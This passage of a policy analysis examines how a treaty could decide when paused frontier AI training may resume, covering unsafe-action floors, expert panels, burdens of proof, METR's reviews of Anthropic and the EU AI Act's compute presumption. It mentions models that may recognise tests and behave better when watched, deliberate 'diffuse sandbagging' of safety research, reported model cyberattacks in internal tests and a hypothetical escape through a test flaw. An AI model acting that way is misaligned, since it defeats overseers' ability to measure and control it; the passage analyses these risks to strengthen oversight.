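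Testers measure the paused model, and their results may also not carry over to the larger model that the resumed run will produce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Suppose three successively larger models had unsafe-action rates of 4, 2 and 1 in 10,000. Extrapolating the trend gives 0.5 in 10,000 for the next one, but experts would want to know why the rate fell. The trend may well continue if larger models follow instructions better. If they are instead better at recognising tests, the lower rates may not reflect how they behave outside tests.

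Experts may also notice threats that nobody has tested for, though they can overlook them too. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August report is that its threat modelling, its account of how its models could cause a catastrophe, is sufficient. More tests of the threats already on the list can't support that claim. The running example has such a gap. A model that deliberately did its safety research slightly badly would have an unsafe-action rate of zero, because it would never take an unauthorised step. Anthropic's report covers this threat as "diffuse sandbagging".

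Experts are sometimes needed to judge whether a model has reached the numerical threshold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic thinks AI that speeds up AI research may become a problem once progress is twice as fast as before AI began to accelerate it. The company said in August that it had not reached that threshold, though with reduced confidence. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so estimating the speedup is partly a matter of judgment.

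### A broad mandate or a narrow one

The broader of the two jobs Finke suggests for an expert council is to forecast the probability of catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if the risk is substantially lower with it than without it. This must be a slip, since that is when the agreement does the most good. A sensible version would end the agreement once the difference became small.

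In principle the broad question is more accurate, because the answer covers every route to catastrophe, including those the treaty doesn't list. But the answer may depend heavily on who sits on the council. Suppose five members put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 30%, and the council reports the median, 5%. If someone who thinks the risk is 20% replaces the most optimistic member, the median triples to 15%, although the evidence hasn't changed. Governments would therefore fight over appointments, in addition to the sovereignty concerns Finke raises. The forecast is also nearly impossible to review. Critics can check whether the reasoning is coherent, but they can't compare a 25-year forecast of extinction with the outcome in time to be useful.

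The narrower job is to judge whether researchers have solved particular technical problems, and Finke bases it on the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics. One candidate problem comes from an agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in which researchers extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove that they meet formal safety requirements. Another is to produce a model above a set level of capability whose outputs researchers can fully explain in terms of "features", the separate concepts the network computes with.

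A narrow mandate intrudes less on sovereignty, because governments decide which problems matter and the council decides only whether they have been solved. Other experts can also recheck a proof or repeat an experiment. But a narrow mandate is less accurate, because researchers could solve every problem on the list while the danger came from somewhere else. Finke accepts that none of these conditions would be enough alone, and notes that there is no agreed precise version of the condition about features. A demanding list also risks a very long false hold, since many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable.

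The narrow mandate seems better for a hybrid test, with one open question added to recover some of the lost accuracy. The panel could decide a few technical points and then say whether it knows of any specific reason to think the measured rate understates the danger. If it does, it has to name the reason so others can examine it.

### Making the determination checkable

Someone who disagrees with a panel should be able to find out whether the disagreement is about the facts, the reasoning or how much risk to accept. The running example makes this impossible, because it says only that the panel "approves". The treaty could add the following terms:

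| What the determination needs | Possible terms in the running example |
|---|---|
| A question fixed in advance | Will the unsafe-action rate stay below 1 in 10,000 throughout the resumed run, including outside tests? |
| A standard of proof | Members approve only if they are at least 90% confident that it will. |
| Access to evidence | The panel can write and run its own tasks, read the full logs and inspect the test environment. |
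| A written record | The panel publishes its reasons, the evidence for each, and a description of anything it had to withhold. |
| Published dissents | Members who disagree with the result, or with the reasons for it, publish their own. |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Members own no shares in any AI developer, take no money from the one under review, and declare personal ties. |

The standard of proof follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false resumption does *k* times as much harm as a false hold, and the panel thinks the system is safe with probability *p*. Approving risks an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*), and refusing risks *p*. Approval is the better choice only if

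*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the panel should approve any system that is more likely than not to be safe, which is roughly the standard in civil courts. If a false resumption is 8 times as bad, the panel needs 89% confidence, and if it is 100 times as bad, 99%. In the earlier example with 400 candidates, a system that passed both the floor and the panel had a 95% chance of being safe, which meets the 89% standard but not the 99% one. If negotiators don't set the required confidence level, each panel member will use their own.

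Dissents matter because an approval alone doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or 5 to 4. The next panel can also learn from them what to look for. If a dissenter warned of a particular weakness in the test environment and a model later escaped through it, the next panel would know whose reasoning to take more seriously.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are probably the closest existing thing to an expert determination about a frontier developer, although Anthropic did not need METR's approval to keep training.

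In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had rated the risk "very low" in February and raised the rating after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. An unreleased model carried out one of those attacks. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that its staff already heavily used Model 2, an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5.

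Much of the argument depends on how far separate pieces of evidence are independent, which is the sort of question an expert panel is meant to judge. Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four subclaims, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models and the alignment assessment. In each, it rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the odds that there is no such misalignment start at even and each piece of evidence triples them. If the four pieces are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If they share a weakness, perhaps because models behave well whenever they suspect a test, together they may be worth little more than one piece, which alone gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

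Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

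For a resumption test, the reason a model is judged safe matters more than its risk rating. Successful alignment training gives some hope that the next model will be safe too, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, more training will gradually remove that reason for confidence. METR's March review has a similar limitation as a guide to resumption. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A panel deciding whether to restart training can't have that kind of evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

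The October review also shows that the outcome of a determination depends on the question and the standard of proof. METR's answer would have supported going ahead if the question had been whether the risk was more likely than not to be low, but the same findings would have supported a refusal if Anthropic had needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. METR had already separated the truth of a conclusion from the quality of the argument for it. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. If a resumption test puts the burden of proof on the developer, the panel should judge the quality of the argument. Otherwise, it could approve a weak safety case because its members happened to be optimistic.

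In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had modest access, working only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November work, but in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable and would be stronger during a pause. METR kept the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

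Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own view. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly one. Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should put more effort into producing new evidence. Where a treaty panel has to keep some evidence secret, a second group with the same access could at least check whether the published reasons match the evidence.

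METR's independence is also in dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close might have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

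The last objection seems the strongest, because rules about shares and friendships wouldn't fix it. The developer at least couldn't dismiss a treaty panel. The social ties are harder to avoid, since few people understand frontier training well and many of them know each other. METR has criticised Anthropic in print, which counts in its favour. But it agreed in March, October and November that the risk was low, so the criticism did the company little harm. A conclusion that training had to stop would test METR's independence more.

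### Westover's argument against safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that expert approval is likely to fail under pressure. Westover wrote the post for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The target is a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails to. The main argument goes roughly like this:

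1. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.
2. Auditors will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments, which will be confusing and controversial.
3. There will be strong pressure, much of it commercial, to continue AI progress.
4. Auditors who face ambiguous evidence and strong pressure will tend to approve.
5. Safety cases will therefore probably fail to stop dangerous models, and companies will carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

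METR's October review supports the first premise, at least for one leading company's best attempt. The argument depends most on the fourth, which Westover leaves implicit. If the developer has the burden of proof and nobody can make a compelling case, an honest panel should refuse every application. That would be a long false hold if the model was in fact safe, and Westover separately worries that safety cases might pause AI for too long and let an adversary get there first. Auditors would give the stamp of approval only if the pressure were strong enough to make them lower their standard. This is plausible, particularly if a company chooses its own auditors, but it is a claim about institutions and doesn't follow from the state of the science.

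Westover also objects that blocking deployment comes too late. By then, a company has made discoveries that others could steal, and it may not be able to slow down as quickly as it expected. A resumption test meets this objection better because it applies before training restarts, but it doesn't address theft unless the panel's mandate covers security.

On the same day, Dario Amodei published a proposal that would address some of the commercial pressure, though he wasn't replying to Westover. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which the government could block releases, internal deployments and frontier training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Companies would have to complete a risk assessment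 each time they began training a new frontier model, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

A government doesn't depend on a developer for its income, and the developer can't dismiss it. But governments have their own reasons to hurry, including growth and competition with China. Under Amodei's proposal, training also goes ahead unless the government finds an unacceptable risk, whereas under a resumption test it stays paused until the panel approves. If Westover is right about the science, the evidence will be unclear in many cases, and whether training proceeds will then depend on which of these defaults applies.

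The value of a government's power to block a training run also depends on how hard the power is to use, and the government might never be able to meet the conditions for using it. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a draft bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, for seeming to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

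Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power despite "many huge problems". He doubts any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather the government make them than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. This is compatible with Westover's view, since Westover objects to relying on safety cases as the main brake but accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace.

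As a stopgap, Westover prefers rules that don't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old, or a cap on the computing power that companies use for such research. These rules are easier to verify, but someone still has to estimate how much they help. Lifland's modelling, which is very uncertain, suggests that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Westover also wants an international ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Ending that ban would require an expert determination that the science exists.

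A numerical floor answers Westover's point about pressure fairly well. In the earlier example, 200 of the 400 candidate systems are unsafe, and 20% of the unsafe ones meet the floor. If the panel gives in completely and approves everything, all 200 unsafe systems pass a test that relies on the panel alone, but only 40 pass one with a hard floor. If the panel gives in only partly and, of the systems that reach it, approves 60% of the unsafe ones and 95% of the safe ones, 24 unsafe systems pass, about 12% of all approvals. The floor also helps with a smaller worry of Westover's, that auditors might favour some companies, because every developer has to meet the same figure.

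The floor does much less about the first premise. If nobody knows what evidence would show that a dangerous model is safe, nobody knows which number would show it either. Suppose the unsafe systems can recognise tests and 90% of them meet the floor, the same share as among the safe ones. Then 180 of each kind get through, and meeting the floor is no evidence of safety. A panel under pressure might still cite the number to justify its approval, which would make the approval look more convincing than it should. The panel's mandate should therefore require it to decide, before each approval, whether the floor still separates safe models from unsafe ones.

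## Presumptions that experts can override with stated reasons

A treaty could give a numerical floor more weight than ordinary evidence without letting it settle every case. The legal tool for this is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that follows from a stated fact unless someone shows sufficient reason against it. Common-law courts, for example, usually presume that a letter arrived if the sender addressed, stamped and posted it correctly, but the addressee may try to show that it never came. In the running example, the treaty could presume that a model with an unsafe-action rate below 1 in 10,000 is safe enough to train further, and let the panel override that presumption if it gives its reasons. (Economists study similar arrangements as rules with escape clauses.)

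### Who has to prove what

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. A party with the burden of producing evidence has to offer enough to make the question worth deciding, and loses straight away if it offers nothing. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker has heard all the evidence and still isn't convinced to the required standard. A developer that applies to resume training would normally have both burdens. A critic who thinks the developer's test was faulty might only have to produce evidence, such as logs that point to a fault. The developer would then have to convince the panel that the test was sound.

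Legal scholars disagree about which burden a presumption shifts. On the account associated with James Bradley Thayer, who published a treatise on evidence in 1898, it shifts only the burden of producing evidence. For example, the presumption that a posted letter arrived vanishes once the addressee testifies that it never came. The court may still treat the posting as evidence, but gives it no special weight. Edmund Morgan, writing in the 1930s, thought this made presumptions too weak, because the reasons for having them remain when someone contradicts them. On his account, a presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the addressee has to convince the court that the letter probably never arrived. US federal courts generally follow Thayer in civil cases, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

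Suppose that meeting the floor creates a presumption for resuming, but the panel then finds transcripts in which the model writes that it is probably being tested. After weighing all the evidence, the panel puts the chance that the model is safe at 60%. If a false resumption does 8 times as much harm as a false hold, the developer's ordinary burden is to raise that chance to 89%. On Thayer's account, the transcripts remove the presumption, the developer falls back on its ordinary burden, and training stays paused. On Morgan's account, the objectors have to show that the model is probably unsafe. The chance that it is unsafe is only 40%, so training resumes, with an expected harm of 3.2 (8 × 0.4) against 0.6 for staying paused. The two accounts lead to opposite decisions whenever the panel's confidence that the model is safe is between 50% and 89%, which probably covers many of the cases a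 panel would see.

The disagreement hardly matters for the opposite presumption, that a model which misses the floor should stay paused, because the developer has to persuade the panel either way. For a presumption in favour of resuming, Thayer's version looks safer, but the presumption may vanish too easily. Testers can probably find a worrying transcript from any frontier model, and if one transcript is enough to remove the presumption, developers gain almost nothing from meeting the floor. Negotiators could fix how much contrary evidence is needed, for example by requiring evidence of a fault large enough to put the true rate above 1 in 10,000.

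### Which way the experts may depart from the number

Experts could be allowed to stop a model that meets the floor, let through one that misses it, or both. The earlier illustration with 400 candidates, half of them unsafe, shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the panel would still approve 20% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, independently of their scores, and overrides the numerical result whenever it disagrees.

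| When experts may override | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Status of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 180 | Necessary and sufficient |
| Only towards caution | 8 | 153 | Necessary |
| Only towards resuming | 72 | 197 | Sufficient |
| In both directions | 40 | 170 | Neither |

The last row has the same figures as a test that relies on the panel alone, because the number has no effect on the outcome if experts may override it in both directions and do so whenever they disagree. A two-way presumption is therefore worth having only if the experts need a stronger reason to depart from the number than to reach the same view without it.

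The panel needs much stronger evidence to approve a model that misses the floor than one that meets it. Among models that miss, unsafe ones outnumber safe ones by 8 to 1. To be 89% confident that one of these models is safe, the panel needs evidence that is 64 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. For a model that meets the floor, a ratio of less than 2 is enough. The panel's ordinary approval has a ratio of only 4.25, so if the panel gives waiver requests the same scrutiny as other applications, it will approve 49 of the models that miss the floor, and 32 of those will be unsafe.

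A presumption in favor of resuming has a similar problem, because only 82% of the 220 models that meet the floor are safe, below the 89% standard. If the treaty lets training resume whenever nobody objects, the standard will be lower in the cases that nobody examines closely. Negotiators who want this presumption should first make the floor strict enough that few unsafe models meet it.

A power to waive also means that meeting the floor is no longer a necessary condition for resuming training, even if the treaty calls it one. Missing the floor only creates a presumption that the model should stay paused. The necessary condition is that the model either meets the floor or obtains a waiver. A government that signed the treaty because it thought nobody could resume above 1 in 10,000 would have misunderstood it.

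Negotiators can keep some flexibility without giving up a hard floor. In the earlier example, a model scored 1.1 in 10,000 and the panel believed that a faulty test explained the excess. Instead of waiving the floor, the panel can void the faulty part of the test and order new tasks, so that the model meets or misses the floor on a valid measurement. The panel should throw out every result from the broken test environment, including the passes, since otherwise it could improve any score by finding fault only with the failures. If negotiators also want to allow waivers, they can cap them. For example, if the panel could excuse a rate of up to 2 in 10,000, that rate would be the hard floor.

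Allowing experts to override the floor only towards caution lets through the fewest unsafe models, but it also holds back the most safe ones and leaves a developer no remedy when the floor itself is wrong. This seems acceptable at the start of a treaty, when nobody knows how well the floor works. The illustration assumes that the panel's overrides are fairly accurate, but people who override numbers in other fields have a mixed record. Negotiators must also decide what happens if the panel deadlocks or misses its deadline, since training would stay paused under a rule that requires the panel's approval but restart under a presumption in favour of resuming.

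### The EU's presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act already contains a presumption of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities, but the provider can contest the classification. Classification requires the provider to assess and reduce the model's risks, among other duties, but doesn't stop training, so a mistake is less serious than it would be in a resumption test.

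*Article 51* links training compute to capabilities, but the link from capabilities to risk is a separate step. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a finding of systemic risk, because the model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. The Commission instead classifies a model once it has those capabilities, but accepts that a provider may argue either that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests or that the model is capable but poses no systemic risk.

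The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out most of the procedure, and the Commission's guidance fills in some details:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so this may happen before training begins.
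2. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons. Before a rejection, the provider may see a draft of the decision and respond.
4. If the Commission accepts, the extra duties end. The provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to be wrong, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

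The provider seems to have the burden of persuasion, as on Morgan's account. Under Article 52, the European Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has failed to demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are a little less clear. They put the burden of "adducing evidence" on the provider, which resembles Thayer's account, and the test is whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider could cast serious doubt on a presumption without disproving it. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court may eventually have to decide how much proof is enough.

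Two details of the guidance would be useful in a resumption test. A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, so the provider can't delay them by filing weak ones. A resumption test could likewise keep training paused during an appeal. The Commission also refuses to count safeguards, existing or planned, as grounds for an exception, because it thinks a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must manage. A resumption test can't copy this fully, since working safeguards are much of what a developer has to show, but it could refuse to count safeguards that the developer hasn't yet built.

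A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations is not presumed harmless. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. It must apply the criteria in an annex to the Act. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-generating model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train. The annex mentions biological sequences among the types of data to consider, which suggests that its drafters had biological risks in mind. However, ESM3 may not qualify, because only a general-purpose model can be designated, and the Commission's guidance excludes models that perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling weather or physical systems.

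A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A resumption test could use a similar rule to stop a developer from reapplying every week until the panel gives in. Six months may be too long for a safe model, particularly if the developer can fix the problem in two weeks.

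European law therefore allows overrides in both directions. A provider must justify lighter treatment than the number implies, and the Commission must justify stricter treatment.

Little is known about how this works in practice. In a July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission announced that its AI Office would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and that the 60-member Scientific Panel had recently held its first meeting. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk. By early December, no successful rebuttal or designation below the numerical threshold seems to have become public. The EU's Digital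 Markets Act has a comparable procedure for large online platforms, under which the Commission has accepted some rebuttals. In September 2023, it found that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser met the numerical thresholds but should not count as gatekeeper services.

Outsiders might not learn much from a successful rebuttal under the AI Act. Providers file their notifications confidentially. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish its reasons for leaving one off.

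The threshold is also becoming outdated. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *Article 51* empowers the Commission to change the threshold for everyone, but the text in force in late July still set it at 10²⁵.

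An outdated number would lead more providers to seek the override. *Article 52* reserves it for exceptional models, but if dozens of unremarkable models exceed 10²⁵ operations, their providers will all have a fair claim to an exception. The Commission would then be deciding most cases individually, which the number was supposed to avoid. It may also not have enough criteria for those decisions. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. Revising the number first is reasonable because it affects more providers, but the Commission needs the criteria when it departs from the number.

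### A waiting period that an agency may lengthen

In a passage that Lifland quotes, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a numerical delay with a one-way override. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could increase the wait substantially, but Amodei doesn't mention a power to shorten it. A company in a hurry could therefore lobby the agency not to extend the wait, but could not get it waived.

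Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Lifland gives the project's own median estimates for two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
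|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates come from the same very uncertain model, so their rough agreement isn't independent support for either. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They point out that Amodei had earlier written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait produces a delay of about a third of a year. At that rate, 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a full year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months. It might take longer, because the 14-day wait produced 2.6 days of delay for each day, which suggests diminishing returns.

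The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore probably more important than the wait's initial length. The passage doesn't specify what the agency must show before it extends the wait, how long an extension may last or whether it may grant several. If the agency has to prove that a particular model is dangerous, it may rarely be able to extend the wait, which would then usually last 60 to 90 days. If it needs no reasons, it could turn a short delay into an indefinite ban. A sensible middle course would let the agency extend the wait for a fixed period whenever it can name an unresolved problem, and require fresh reasons for each further extension.

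A company could also avoid the wait by disputing whether the rule applies. The rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", though Lifland's estimates generously assume that it covers every incremental improvement. A company that gives its researchers ten small updates instead of one large one can claim that none of them was significant. An override that can only add caution protects less than it seems to if the company can decide when the rule applies. The agency should compare each update with the last model that completed its wait, so that it measures the total improvement since then.

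Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it may lengthen this over time. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work is exempt, which avoids one of the harms of a false hold. The company's delay to its next pretraining run can also be lengthened but not shortened. The run will not start before January, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. But Parekh adds that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. A company that sets its own rule can also drop it, so only an outside body could ensure that the override can lengthen the wait but never shorten it.

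A minimum wait can't replace the panel's finding in a resumption test, because it runs out whether or not the model is safe. It would give the panel time to run its own tests, and the time may be useful in other ways. The Straits Times reports that the pretraining delay helped Anthropic move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

### When the government has to prove the danger

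Weeks earlier, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress with a very different burden of proof. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin criticised this as an "enormously high bar".

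A waiting period holds the company back until the time is up, and the agency may extend it, whereas the draft bill lets the company go ahead until the government has won in court. The government would bear both burdens, although the company holds most of the evidence about its own model. The word "imminent" is another obstacle. A court might accept that a 20% chance of catastrophe is a catastrophic risk, but the danger from a training run that takes months, and whose product becomes dangerous only after people start using it, may not look imminent until it is too late to stop.

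There is a decent case for putting a heavy burden on the government when training is permitted and the government wants to interrupt it. Blocking a model can cost a company billions of dollars, and officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike or to help its rivals. Requiring a judge to hear evidence gives some protection against that. After a pause, however, somebody has already decided that the danger justified stopping. If the same burden applied then, every uncertain case would end in resumption. If the developer instead had to prove safety to an 89% standard, a model with a 70% chance of being safe would stay paused. Under the draft bill's rule, it would resume unless the government could show that the remaining 30% risk was both catastrophic and imminent.

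A court could still be useful in a resumption test if its task were narrower. It could check whether the panel answered the question in its mandate, applied the right standard of proof and gave adequate reasons, while leaving the technical judgment to the panel.

### What adequate reasons contain

An expert who overrides the number either rejects a premise behind it, such as the assumption that the test tasks resemble real use, or cites a danger that the number doesn't measure. The expert should state in writing which premise or danger it is, so that other experts can check it.

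A panel that overrides a presumption should also name its evidence, so that others with access can examine it, and describe what result would change its mind. If no result would, the panel is objecting to the floor itself rather than to how it applies to this model, and should say so. The override should have an expiry date, because evidence about one model becomes outdated as methods improve.

Suppose a developer in the running example reports 20 unsafe actions in a million tasks, a rate of 0.2 in 10,000, and the panel refuses to let training resume. An adequate statement might read:

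> The measured rate meets the floor, but we reject the premise that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary work. We gave it 2,000 tasks copied from the developer's internal logs, after removing the usual signs of a test. It took an unauthorised step in 6 of them, a rate of 30 in 10,000. The logs are in the annex. We will withdraw this objection if the model completes 30,000 new tasks of this kind without an unauthorised step. This decision expires in 90 days.

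A critic can dispute every part of this, for example by arguing that the 2,000 tasks might be unusually hard or that the six actions might come from a single broken environment. But if the tasks are independent, a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has less than a one in ten million chance of failing six or more of them, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The condition for reversal is demanding but achievable, and 30,000 clean tasks is about the minimum that can support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

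An inadequate statement might read:

> We have considered the evidence and remain concerned about the model's alignment. Because the harm could be severe and recent developments have been rapid, we do not believe it would be prudent to resume training now. We will keep reviewing the matter.

The panel could issue this statement about any model, including a perfectly safe one. It doesn't identify any evidence or explain why the low rate is misleading, so the developer can't tell what to fix. A statement approving a model above the floor because of "substantial improvements in the developer's safety culture" would be just as poor, and more dangerous.

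Requiring reasons has a drawback, because experts sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can explain it. An engineer who has read thousands of transcripts may distrust a model without being able to say much about why. The treaty could let the panel delay training for 30 days on suspicion alone, once per application, to give it time to design a test for the suspected problem. Publishing reasons also shows the developer what to train against. If the panel reveals its disguised tasks, the next model may learn to recognise them, so the panel should describe the kind of task it used and keep the retest tasks secret.

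What happens when an override expires should depend on whether it allowed or blocked training. When a waiver for a missed floor expires, training should stop again unless the panel renews the waiver. When a refusal expires, the developer should get a new decision by a fixed date, but training should not restart automatically. If it did, a developer could end the pause by keeping the panel too busy to renew its objection.

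## What happens when people may override a number

Experts can give clear reasons for departing from a number and still make worse decisions than if they had followed it. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed when experts should override a formula in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because a broken leg nearly always keeps people at home and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula.

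### When an override is justified

Suppose the formula gives the man a 90% chance of going, or odds of 9 to 1. To bring that below 50%, the observer needs a fact that is more than 9 times as likely to be true if the man stays at home as if he goes out. A broken leg easily qualifies. If the man only looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay in, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and he will probably still go. The fact also has to be new to the formula. If the formula already uses the man's age, an observer who lowers the odds because he seems too old for late films is counting his age twice.

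People tend to see exceptions like the broken leg more often than they occur. They remember the hunches that turned out well and often never learn what would have happened if they had followed the formula. The details of one case also feel more informative than a statistic about a thousand others. In a 1996 preface to his 1954 book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that researchers had by then compared informal judgment with formulas in 136 studies. Judgment was more accurate in no more than 5% of them, and the two were about equally accurate in many of the others.

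A modest tendency to see broken legs that aren't there can make predictions much worse. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a broken leg, and the observer spots all of them but also wrongly sees a comparable obstacle in a tenth of the rest. The formula predicts that everyone will go, and it is correct for 90% of the people without a broken leg.

| What the observer sees | People | Errors without overrides | Errors with overrides |
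|---|---|---|---|
| A real broken leg | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An imaginary one | 99 | 10 | 89 |
| Nothing unusual | 891 | 89 | 89 |
| Total | 1,000 | 109 | 178 |

The observer never misses a broken leg but still makes 63% more errors than the formula does alone.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

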